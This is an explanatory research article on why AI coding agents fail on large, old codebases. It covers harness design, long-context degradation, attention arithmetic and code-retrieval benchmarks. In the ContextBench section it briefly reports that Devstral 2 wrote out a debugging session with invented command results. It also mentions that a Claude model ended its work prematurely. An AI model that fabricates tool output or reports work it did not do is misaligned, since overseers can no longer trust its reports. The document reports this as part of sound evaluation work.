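# Why AI coding agents fail on large, old codebases, and whether the failures are structural

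## How a coding agent works, and what would make a failure structural

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, with little or no human help between steps. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are widely used examples. Every coding agent consists of a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces more text. The harness is the program that puts together the model's input, runs the commands in its output, and ends the work. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, divides the harness into seven subsystems, including the main loop, the tools, memory handling and permission checks. The smallest harness in the study covers all of this in about 100 lines of code.

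Different coding agents fail in similar ways on large, old codebases, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the failures follow from how language models compute and will persist however good the models become. Others think they are ordinary engineering problems that shrink with each release. To judge between these views, it helps to know what happens when an agent fixes a bug.

### One bug fix, step by step

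In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built Ark, a small agent for teaching whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. One of its ten test tasks is an off-by-one error in the code that splits an online shop's catalogue into pages. The task description reads like a bug report and does not name the file at fault. Running on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Ark fixed the bug in 18 seconds with six tool calls and 2,430 tokens. Six of the ten runs followed the same order: list the files, read some, write a patch, apply it, run the tests. On the catalogue bug, those steps are as follows.

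The harness first builds the input by joining a standing set of instructions to the text of the bug report. In Ark, these instructions are 33 lines long and cover the model's role, the available tools and the reply format. If the project has a context file, which contains project instructions (AGENTS.md is one example), the harness adds that too. Software then converts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, each often a short word or part of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary.

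The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Attention connects distant parts of the input. For each token, the model forms a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, with larger weights on those that score as more relevant. The weights add up to one, so any weight on an additional token leaves less for the others.

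The first reply contains a line of reasoning and a request to list the files. The model cannot open a folder itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the resulting list, which includes `products.py`, to its record and calls the model again. The next reply is a request for the contents of that file. A later one contains a patch, which specifies the lines to remove and their replacements. Ark checks that the patch fits the file, prompts the user for approval, applies the patch to a temporary copy of the project and runs the tests. At least one test that failed before the fix now passes.

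The model keeps nothing between these calls. A call doesn't change its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the model has nowhere else to store a record. Engineers call such a system stateless. The agent appears to remember the file list only because the harness sends it again. In Codex, each new input within a task repeats the whole previous input and adds the latest output and tool result. OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier work on the repeated part, which saves computation but gives the model no memory. Anthropic uses this statelessness to recover from crashes. It stores the session log outside the harness, so a new copy of the harness can load the log and continue from the last event.

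Keeping a model's weights fixed is more a deployment choice than a technical necessity. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, describes a 27-billion-parameter model that diagnosed its own errors on mathematics problems and edited its weights to correct them. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that one edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems the model had not seen before. The edit weakened an internal direction that separated finished answers from answers that ran out of tokens. Storing thousands of facts about one company's software in the weights is a different task, and the agents described above do not attempt it. They carry information from step to step only as text.

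That text grows. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the 200th call carries 200,000 tokens, and the whole run has sent about 20 million. The context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, limits the size of each call, and in Codex it has to hold the output as well as the input. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request. At some point the harness has to leave something out. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which engineers call compaction. Ark sends only the four most recent steps, plus a list of the files it has read. If Ark reads a file in step 1, the file's text is missing from step 6 onward, although the input still lists the file as read. An error about that file in step 7 would look like the model's mistake, even though the harness had dropped the text.

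### What makes a codebase legacy

Ark's test project is a toy shop with eight main files. A legacy codebase, meaning old software still in use, differs from that project in four ways.

A large codebase can exceed the model's context window. At roughly ten tokens a line, a million lines of code come to ten million tokens, ten times the capacity of a one-million-token window. The agent therefore works from a selection of the code, which somebody or something has to choose.

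Legacy software also tends to have few tests, and an agent relies on tests to detect its mistakes. Ark failed two tasks even though its patches passed the visible tests. In one, the patch handled every invalid order that those tests covered, but raised the wrong kind of error for a customer record without an id. In the other, Ark renamed a function and updated its definition and the visible test, but missed a module that still used the old name. Valente caught both errors with hidden tests run afterwards, which an old payroll system would not have.

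A model's training data contains little code that uses languages and frameworks few people use, or that one company wrote for itself. New technology presents the same problem. When Anthropic had a Claude model build applications with AI features, getting those features right took repeated work on the prompts, because the relevant knowledge was too recent for the training data to cover well.

Decisions that nobody recorded are the hardest to deal with. Suppose an invoice routine rounds in an odd way because one customer's accounting system expects it, and the only person who knew this has retired. The code shows the rounding but not the reason for it. An agent or a new employee can't recover that reason by reading more, and may mistake the rounding for a bug and change it.

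### Five failures, four causes and a test

On large, old codebases, agents become less accurate as their input grows, even while it still fits in the context window, and the input eventually outgrows the window. Each new session (a continuous stretch of work) starts without what earlier sessions established. Repeating a task under identical conditions gives different results. Agents also break explicit rules in their input. When a company trains a model further on its own code, the model often adapts poorly or loses abilities it had before.

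Each of these could have any of four causes.

| Cause | What it covers | Single change that would remove the failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's computation | Attention over a limited window; no record of earlier calls | Only a different kind of model |
| Training | What the weights have and have not picked up | Other weights, with the same harness and input |
| The harness | What the software sends, runs and checks | Another harness, with the same model |
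| Missing information | Facts that nobody supplied | Adding the fact to the input |

A failure's cause can be identified by changing one thing at a time and seeing which change makes the failure go away. In the case of Ark's incomplete rename, if the failure disappears when the harness sends the full history instead of the last four steps, the harness was at fault. If a stronger model finds the forgotten module from the same input, the cause was in training. If adding one line to the task description ("the reports module uses this function too") is enough, the agent lacked information. Valente ran each task only once, with one model, so the cause of this failure has not been established.

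Much of the research has not varied one thing at a time. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source agents, seven of which rely mainly on the simple loop that Ark uses. Rombaut points out that earlier studies of agent behaviour ran different models in different harnesses, so nobody can tell whether the model or the harness made the difference. Identical runs can also end differently by chance, so a single success after a change proves little.

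A failure is structural when it follows from how the model computes, so that better training or a better harness can reduce it or work around it but cannot remove its cause. Statelessness is a clear example. Ark's 18-line loop works around it so well that a user may never notice, but the model still retains nothing between calls, and the problem returns when the record outgrows the context window or someone closes the session.

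A workaround can also hide a cause that is not structural. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early as it approached what it took to be the end of its context window. Compaction did not fix this, so they had the harness periodically clear the window and start a fresh agent with written handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not have the problem, so they dropped the resets. The problem largely went away with new weights, which places its cause in training. When the same engineers later tried to simplify their harness by cutting many parts at once, they got worse results and could not tell which parts had mattered, so they went back to removing one component at a time.

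### The dispute

The clearest claim of structural weakness comes from *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (Matias, Freire and colleagues, January 2026), which reviewed 87 papers from 2020 to 2024 and collected 110 passages about persistent weaknesses of language models. Of these passages, 34 concern faulty code, 25 concern sensitivity to the wording of a task, and 24 concern shallow understanding, which fails on unfamiliar frameworks and questions of architecture. Another eight concern performance and resources, including large codebases and long inputs. Matias and colleagues describe such limitations as "not readily addressed through improved prompting, parameter tuning, or enhanced training data". They attribute the faulty code to models reasoning from statistical associations without a grounded understanding of what the code means.

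The evidence is weaker than the claim, because a count of passages shows how often researchers ran into a weakness but not what would remove it. The review covers models such as GPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, mostly on separate tasks like summarising a function or repairing a known bug. One of the remedies it lists is replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which amounts to better training. Matias and colleagues concede that richer context and more careful prompting can partly relieve many of the weaknesses, and that some may be artefacts of poor evaluation. Their list is a good guide to where agents may fail, but it doesn't establish the causes.

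*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from probability, so its case doesn't depend on any particular model. In the usual agent, the model's output determines each next step, and that output is a random draw from a distribution. If each step is right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the run, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, a 100-step run succeeds 37% of the time. A better model with *p* = 0.999 succeeds 90% of the time at 100 steps, but its success rate still falls to 37% at 1,000. Real runs fail less often than the formula predicts, because a failing test can expose a wrong step and later steps can undo it. Still, the argument explains why long tasks are harder than short ones even when no single step is hard.

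Qi and colleagues propose writing the loop in ordinary code and calling the model only where the task needs judgement. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a computer desktop, their agent succeeded 86.8% of the time within 15 steps using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The leaderboard entry for the same model scored 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The two harnesses may differ in other ways too, and Qi and colleagues exempt open-ended exploration from their claim, though finding a bug in unfamiliar code often requires it. If the remedy works, the failure is in the harness, although the model's output within each call is still drawn at random. Qi and colleagues call the failures "architectural", referring to the agent's architecture.

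The opposing view is that most of this shrinks with time. Anthropic's engineers treat every part of a harness as an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and they expect such assumptions to go out of date. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) reports results from 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. Changing the model within one harness, SWE-agent, moved the success rate by up to 51.5 points. The effect of changing the harness while keeping the same model fell with each generation of Claude, from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

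That trend is less smooth than it looks. The 3.8-point gap leaves out a third harness in the same data, EPAM-AI, which reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points above SWE-agent's 66.6%. The 0.9-point gap compares a different pair of harnesses than the other two figures do. Failures can also remain when two harnesses converge. With Opus 4.5, both still missed about a fifth of the tasks, and their outcomes matched on 93% of all tasks.

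Twelve of the tasks that no agent solved needed a change of ten lines or fewer in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take less than an hour. In one task, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens and saves the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubles again at every reload. The correct fix is three lines that restore the original value before saving. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but it tried to prevent it by editing four display files. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to this kind of misjudgement about which part of a program should change, and suspect that larger models alone may not solve the problem.

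Their newest model is now several releases old, so the suspicion may already be out of date. In their data, though, switching among 14 models and eight harnesses eliminated none of the twelve failures. The remaining explanations are a weakness common to all those models or information missing from the bug reports. The second deserves more attention than it usually gets. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), supplying missing context and hidden constraints often matters more than using a more intelligent model. An easy test for the plotting bug would be to add one sentence to the report, saying that a saved figure must keep its original resolution, and run the same agents again several times with everything else unchanged.

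## Experiments that change only the length of the input

A million-line codebase differs from Ark's toy shop in many ways at once, so when an agent fails there, we can't tell whether the amount of text caused the failure. To isolate the effect of length, researchers keep the question and the facts needed to answer it the same and add irrelevant text. If accuracy falls while the input still fits in the context window, the model has long-context degradation.

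The earliest tests hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long document and asked the model about it. Models soon scored almost perfectly, partly because the question usually repeated words from the needle. Work on the "lost in the middle" effect found that models use facts in the middle of a long prompt less well than facts at either end. RULER, a harder benchmark from 2024, added tasks that combine several pieces of evidence. NoLiMa, from 2025, removed the words shared between question and needle. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.

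### Context Rot

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes text-retrieval software, so it stands to gain if models handle long inputs badly, but it released the code for repeating its tests.

In the main experiment, the filler was either a set of essays or a set of research papers. One question was about the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate, and the needle was a sentence recommending writing every week. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some close to the question's wording and some vaguer, and checked that the filler contained no other answer. It then tested eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. It set most models to pick the most likely token every time. Chroma made 194,480 calls across the needle experiments.

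Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster for the vaguer needles. The models handled those needles well in short inputs, so the questions were not too hard in themselves. "Lost in the middle" can't explain the decline, because the needle's position made no notable difference. Chroma plots the results as curves and gives no overall figure for the drop.

Chroma also changed the filler in two ways. First, it added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but do not answer the question, such as one about a tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and these losses grew as the input got longer. Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Second, Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences. All 18 models did better on the shuffled text than on the coherent original,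 and Chroma has no explanation for this.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with a chat assistant. The full history averaged 113,000 tokens, and a version with only the relevant parts averaged 300. Every model did better on the short version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the full history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting. This test isolates the effect of length less well than the needle test, because the long version also contains distractors and requires the model to find the relevant parts.

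In the simplest task, which needed no search, models had to copy a sequence that repeated one word, such as "apple", with a single different word ("apples") somewhere in it. Lengths ranged from 25 to 10,000 words, and every model copied less accurately as the sequences got longer. At around 500 to 750 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro began producing words that were not in the input. However, the output grows with the input in this task, so a longer sequence also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

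### When the model can recite the evidence

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models fail on long inputs only because they don't find the right sentence. The paper takes short problems that models usually solve, splits each into evidence and question, and puts filler between the two. The problems came from school mathematics (the GSM8K test), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and small programming tasks (HumanEval). A fourth task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three.

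In a separate call, Du and colleagues had the model recite the evidence and the question, and counted the recitation as correct only if every token matched. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, passed this check on 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, the same number as for the short versions. Its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2 points. Across tasks and models, Du and colleagues reported drops of between 13.9% and 85%.

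Their remedy was to have the model recite the relevant evidence first, then start a fresh call containing only the recitation and the question. Mistral 7B, the other small open model, gave these results on the mathematics problems with essays as filler:

| Filler tokens | Answering directly | Reciting, then answering in a fresh call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
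| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

More than half of the loss in accuracy came with the first 3,750 tokens, about a ninth of Mistral's 32,000-token window. This remedy recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a harness could apply it without changing the model. GPT-4o lost less accuracy on two question-answering tasks from RULER, and the remedy improved its score by at most 4 points.

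The recitation test shows that a model can find the evidence when told to recite it. This is weaker than "perfect retrieval", because the model may not have found the evidence in the separate call in which it answered the question. Reciting the evidence first improves the answers, but that could be because it forces the model to search or because it shortens the input.

With one exception, the large commercial models of the time held up much better. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace as filler, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics, 3 on programming and none on the sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics. The exception was a Claude Sonnet model, whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than reasoned badly. Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on the commercial models,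 which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so the finding about retrieval rests on two small models.

### How attention spreads thin

The usual explanation for the decline starts from the fact that attention weights add up to one. A model contains many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. For the token it is processing, a head scores every token available to it, then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

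Suppose one token matters and its score exceeds that of each of *N* other tokens by a margin *m*. Its weight is then

*w* = *e*ᵐ / (*e*ᵐ + *N*).

With a margin of 8, *e*ᵐ is about 2,981. Against 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 2,981 / 3,981, or 75% of the weight. The margin stays the same as the input grows, but the other tokens' share of the total keeps rising:

| Other tokens | Weight with a margin of 8 | Margin needed for a weight of 75% |
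| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

Solving the formula for the margin gives *m* = ln *N* + ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)). The weight stays constant only if the margin grows with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase.

The vectors that go into the scores have limited size, because the model rescales them at each layer and its weights are fixed. Every head therefore has a largest possible margin, *M*, whatever the text. No single token can then get a weight above *e*ᴹ / (*e*ᴹ + *N*), which falls to zero in proportion to 1/*N* as *N* grows. Better training can raise *M* but can't make it infinite, so in that sense the spreading is structural.

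The bound implies much less about any particular window. A head with a margin of 20 would still give the relevant token 99.8% of the weight among a million others, and would drop to 75% only at about 160 million. Whether attention spreads thin within a one-million-token window depends on the margins that training has produced. A model could also counter the effect directly by scaling its scores with the logarithm of the input's length, which changes its computation only slightly. Multiplying every score by 1.86, for example, turns a margin of 8 into 14.9, which would keep the relevant token's weight at 75%.

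The one-head picture also ignores how much the scores of the other tokens vary in a real model. Most score far below the relevant token and receive little weight, but a few near-matches may score almost as high. If ten tokens tie with the relevant one, its weight is at most about 9%, however short the input. The damage from distractors therefore has little to do with length, although a longer input has room for more of them.

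A small weight can also be enough. The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token, and vectors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel. If the million other vectors were all independent and of equal length, the relevant token's 0.3% would still be about three times as strong as their combined noise. With 1,000 other tokens, it would be about 94 times as strong. Real text is repetitive, so the vectors cancel less completely, but a model has many heads over many layers, and later layers can amplify a faint signal or combine several.

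### Other explanations, and the experiments that separate them

Another possible cause is a shortage of long examples in training. In a training text of 8,000 tokens, 7,999 pairs of tokens are adjacent, but only 1,000 pairs are 7,000 tokens apart and none are 30,000 apart. Llama and Mistral encode position so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them, and a long input can contain distances that were rare or absent in training. Du and colleagues favour this explanation, following earlier work that traced long-context failures to a bias in the positions that occur in training.

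A third possible cause is that the filler's content distracts the model. Du and colleagues tested all three causes by varying the filler and its place. In one version they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The evidence and question kept their distant positions, but the model had no extra tokens to spread its attention over.

| Filler | More tokens share the attention | Evidence far from question | Drop at 30,000 tokens of filler |
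| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitespace, between evidence and question | Yes | Yes | 7 points (Llama, mathematics) to 48 (Llama, sums) |
| Whitespace, before the evidence | Yes | No | Up to 17 points (Mistral) and 20 (Llama) |
| Masked, between evidence and question | No | Yes | 8 points (Mistral, programming) to 50 (Llama, sums and programming) |

Neither attention spread nor distance can explain all three rows. Performance drops even when the filler is masked, so that attention can't spread over it. It also drops when the evidence is next to the question, where distance between them can't be the cause. Distraction by the filler's meaning plays little part in either drop, since whitespace has almost no meaning. These two small models appear to have at least two separate weaknesses.

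Masked filler often hurt performance more than whitespace did. On mathematics, Llama lost 19.6 points with masked filler and 7 with whitespace, and on programming it lost 50 and 19.4. If the main problem were attention being spread too thin, masking should have helped. Some of the damage may come from the masking itself, because a 30,000-token gap that the model can't attend to is unlike anything in its training. Even so, the result suggests that the attention formula isn't the whole explanation.

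Chroma's shuffled-text result also doesn't fit that formula well, because shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The order and content of the filler must affect the scores. Chroma points to similar evidence from Latent List, a test in which the model tracks a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Filler made of list operations that cancel each other out lowered accuracy more than filler made of print statements. This suggests that thousands of lines that touch the same variable as the bug could harm a coding agent's performance more than the same amount of unrelated code.

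Some of the measured decline comes from caution rather than a loss of ability. Chroma attributes much of the gap in Claude's results on the chat histories to the models' tendency to decline to answer when a question seems ambiguous. Training determines how cautious a model is, and a less cautious one might have scored higher with the same attention weights.

### How far the decline has shrunk

Labs now test long inputs mainly with MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation with several similar requests and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. The hardest common version has eight such requests, so every input contains seven distractors.

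In early 2026, most models did badly on this test near one million tokens. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* gives scores that Anthropic released, and CodingFleet adds scores for later models. The latest figures come from the September launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | MRCR, eight requests, up to 1M tokens | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | AI Insight Log |
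| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9% | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

OpenAI's error rate fell from 63.4% with GPT-5.4, released in March, to 3.7% with GPT‑6 Astra six months later. Accuracy also dropped less as inputs grew longer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs twice as long, while Astra scored 100% and 96.3%. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, an independent comment on the release, Willison (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting difficulties of long inputs.

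New models removed nearly all of the MRCR decline on the same inputs, so by the test of changing one thing at a time, most of the decline came from the model's weights. The attention design may also have changed, however, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe it. Progress has not been steady either. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6, the version before it. (*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) puts Opus 4.6 slightly lower, at 76%.) Such a large drop between neighbouring versions is hard to explain by a fixed limit on attention, and suggests that accuracy on long inputs depends heavily on training choices.

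MRCR mostly measures finding and copying. GraphWalks also requires the model to trace paths through a list of links between nodes. The score falls if the answer omits correct nodes or includes wrong ones. According to Agentpedia, which reports figures from Anthropic's documentation, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on the path-tracing task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Chroma notes that a longer input also means a larger graph, which makes the problem harder, so the decline isn't purely an effect of length.

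A second GraphWalks task avoids part of this difficulty because the model only has to find the nodes that link directly to a given node. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at one million tokens, 18 points more than on path tracing at the same length. The newest models can evidently look things up in a very long input, but they still make mistakes when they have to chain many lookups together. Much of an agent's work in a large codebase requires such chains, for example to follow a value from a web form through six functions into a database. An experiment like that of Du and colleagues, with the number of steps fixed and only the filler growing, would show how much of the remaining loss is due to length.

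Accuracy inside the window has risen, but the window has hardly grown, and a million lines of code still don't fit. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take one million tokens in February 2024. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same figure for Anthropic's newest model. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Input for that model costs twice as much per token once a request passes 272,000 tokens.

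### Length in coding work

Early coding results showed the same pattern as the laboratory tests. *AOCI* (Liu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that increasing the code given to Claude 2 from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens cut its success rate on SWE-bench from 1.96% to 1.22%. Both rates are so low that the example is only of historical interest.

More recent evidence is less alarming. *CORVUS* (Zheng, O'Brien et al., 2026) examined how an agent's input fills up. A file's text stays in the history even after the agent edits the file, and reading the file again adds another copy. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4, 834 of 3,207 file reads were repeats. *CORVUS* changed the harness to keep a single, current copy of each file, and compared the two designs on 573 tasks with four models. The change made the final inputs 15% to 32% shorter and some models needed fewer steps, but success rates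 stayed about the same.

That is only limited evidence that length does little harm in real coding work, because the change in length was small. By the attention formula, shortening an input by 32% lowers the margin a token needs by only 0.4, whereas going from 1,000 tokens to a million raises it by 6.9. The experiment suggests that trimming duplicates mainly saves money. A harness would have to cut the input far more to have much effect on accuracy.

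*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes Volt, an agent that can split a long file into items, send each item to the model in its own short call, and combine the answers with ordinary code. The paper compares Volt with Claude Code on Oolong, a test whose questions require combining information from all over a long text. Volt scored higher at every length from 32,000 tokens to one million. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6, so the gain came from the harness and not from a better model. The agents also differ in how they store and summarise their history, so splitting may not explain all of the gain.

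Splitting works when every item needs the same treatment. A bug fix usually depends on a few files out of thousands, so the input can't be shortened until those files are found. The recite-first remedy also depends on finding the right text. When Du and colleagues tried it on RULER with the small open models, the models failed to recite the right passages and answered less accurately than they did from the full text.

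## Finding the right code in a repository too large to read

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many servers, has about 1.4 million lines of Go in 22,000 files, according to Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*. At roughly ten tokens a line, that is 14 million tokens. An agent that filled a million-token context window with this code would see a fourteenth of it and have no room left to work.

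A single fix depends on only a small part of a large repository. *ContextBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,136 real programming tasks, specifies the code a developer has to see to complete each one. That code averages about 460 lines in four files, or some 4,600 tokens. In Kubernetes, that would be about one line in every 3,000, and the agent would have to work out which lines it needed.

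### What agents retrieve and what a fix needs

Li and colleagues started with 4,497 tasks from four existing benchmarks, removed duplicates and kept the harder ones, such as those few agents had solved or those whose fixes touch distant parts of a project. The final set covers 66 repositories and eight programming languages.

For each task, a developer started from the accepted fix and traced the code it depends on, including the functions it calls and the classes it inherits from. This took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5 then received only the traced code and tried five times to write a fix. If any attempt passed the project's tests, the code counted as sufficient, and a second developer removed any redundant code. If all five failed, two more developers traced the code independently, and all three developers agreed on a final version.

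Most bugs have more than one correct fix, so a reference traced from a single fix could be arbitrary. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the tracing with a different correct patch for 82 tasks. The two versions overlapped by 95% on average.

Before submitting a patch, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. Recall is the share of the reference code that appears in this list. Precision is the share of the list that is in the reference code. If a fix needs 100 lines and the agent lists 200, including 60 of those 100, its recall is 60% and its precision is 30%.

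Li and colleagues ran five agents, all using GPT-5, on 500 of the tasks. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, searches with ordinary shell commands. SWE-agent and OpenHands add special tools for browsing files, Agentless follows a fixed series of stages, and Prometheus searches a graph of the repository.

| Agent (all with GPT-5) | Recall, files | Recall, lines | Precision, lines | Tasks fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
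| mini-SWE-agent | 68% | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
| Agentless | 61% | 46% | 32% | 45.2% |
| SWE-agent | 73% | 48% | 23% | 49.0% |
| OpenHands | 73% | 47% | 20% | 49.0% |
| Prometheus | 72% | 58% | 20% | 51.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that elaborate search tools add little, since the simplest agent found the largest share of the relevant lines. The fix rates are also close together, and with 500 tasks each has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so their order could partly be luck. Even so, the fix rates follow recall for files more closely than recall for lines. That would make sense if an agent can easily read a few more lines of a file it has open but can't use a file it never found.

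Changing the model made a bigger difference. With mini-SWE-agent as the harness throughout, the fix rate ranged from 36.4% to 53.0%.

### Not found, or found and not used

Li and colleagues also recorded every piece of code an agent opened and calculated how much of the reference code it opened but left out of its final list. They call these omissions a key bottleneck. The omitted share was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2.

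If GPT-5 kept 82% of the needed code it opened and ended up with 61% of all the needed lines (its recall), then by a rough estimate it opened 74% of those lines and never saw the other 26%.

| Model (all with mini-SWE-agent) | Never opened | Opened, then left out | In the final list (recall) | Precision, lines | Tasks fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 13% | 61% | 30% | 47.2% |
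| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 14% | 59% | 37% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 24% | 31% | 53% | 36.4% |
| Devstral 2 | 28% | 31% | 40% | 49% | 40.2% |

Agents miss code both by never opening it and by opening it but leaving it out of their final list. The two models with the best fix rates missed about twice as much the first way as the second. This estimate divides one average by another and assumes that the left-out shares refer to lines, which Li and colleagues don't specify. If the shares refer to whole functions and classes, GPT-5 and Claude still miss more code by not opening it. The final list is also self-reported, and a model may use code that it doesn't list.

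Devstral's figures are less reliable. It sometimes wrote out an entire debugging session in a single reply, in one case with 107 commands and invented results. Li and colleagues also suspect that it had seen the benchmark's solutions in training.

Li and colleagues traced by hand two failures in which an agent missed code it needed to read. In Django, a web framework, a bug report described an unwanted error about two models sharing a database table. Agentless opened ten files about models and configuration but not the file that raises the error, so all its later work was in the wrong place. Prometheus found the right class in the `requests` library and read the methods that get and set values, but not the constructor. Its patch then passed the constructor a kind of object it can't accept, and 26 tests failed.

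When OpenHands tried to fix a bug that made Django ignore a time-zone setting, a keyword search led it to the MySQL code. It fixed only that code, even though a directory listing had also shown folders for SQLite and Oracle, and the agent had reproduced the bug in SQLite.

A cleaner test would give agents the reference code at the start and count how many failures disappear. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the reference code, but they did this to validate the reference, not to compare the result with ordinary runs.

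### Code that looks relevant, and code that is out of date

High recall is hard partly because the code that resembles a task is often not the code the task depends on. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this "context utility dilution" in *Rivet*. In their example, an agent has to write a function, `is_json_serializable`, in an existing Python project. A search for similar code returns snippets about JSON and type checking. The agent also needs the project's own helper functions, the places that will call the new function, and the configuration it must run under. Most of these don't have to mention JSON, and the similar snippets take up space in the agent's context.

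The Rivet system first looks for the files where the new code belongs. It ranks every file separately by shared words, similarity of meaning, and import links to files that already look relevant. A file's score is the sum of 1/(κ + rank) over the three rankings, where κ is a constant. With κ = 60, a file ranked third, fifth and second scores 0.047, while a file ranked first for shared words but hundredth on the other two scores only 0.029. From the highest-scoring files, Rivet follows imports, calls and configuration links to collect what the new code depends on. If space runs short, it reduces a function to its signature or a summary before dropping it entirely.

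Pan and colleagues tested Rivet with four models on two code-generation benchmarks, with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens of repository code. Rivet had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations and beat the strongest alternative by 3.7 to 5.2 points on average. The main comparison held the model and token limit constant, so the gain came from choosing different code. GPT-5-mini with Rivet outperformed GPT-5 without it. Both token limits are tiny by current standards, though, and an agent with a million tokens has less need to be so selective.

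The agent's copy of a file can also go out of date, because the history keeps the old text after the agent edits the file. In one run described by Zheng and colleagues, an agent read a speech-recognition file, edited it, then tried a second edit based on the original copy. The second edit failed because the text it was meant to replace was gone. Keeping one current copy of each file left success rates about the same, as the previous section explained, but on one benchmark it cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's steps per task from 45 to 28 and the cost from $5.27 to $2.62. The agent can see that an edit has failed, so the failure usually wastes time without ruining the whole task.

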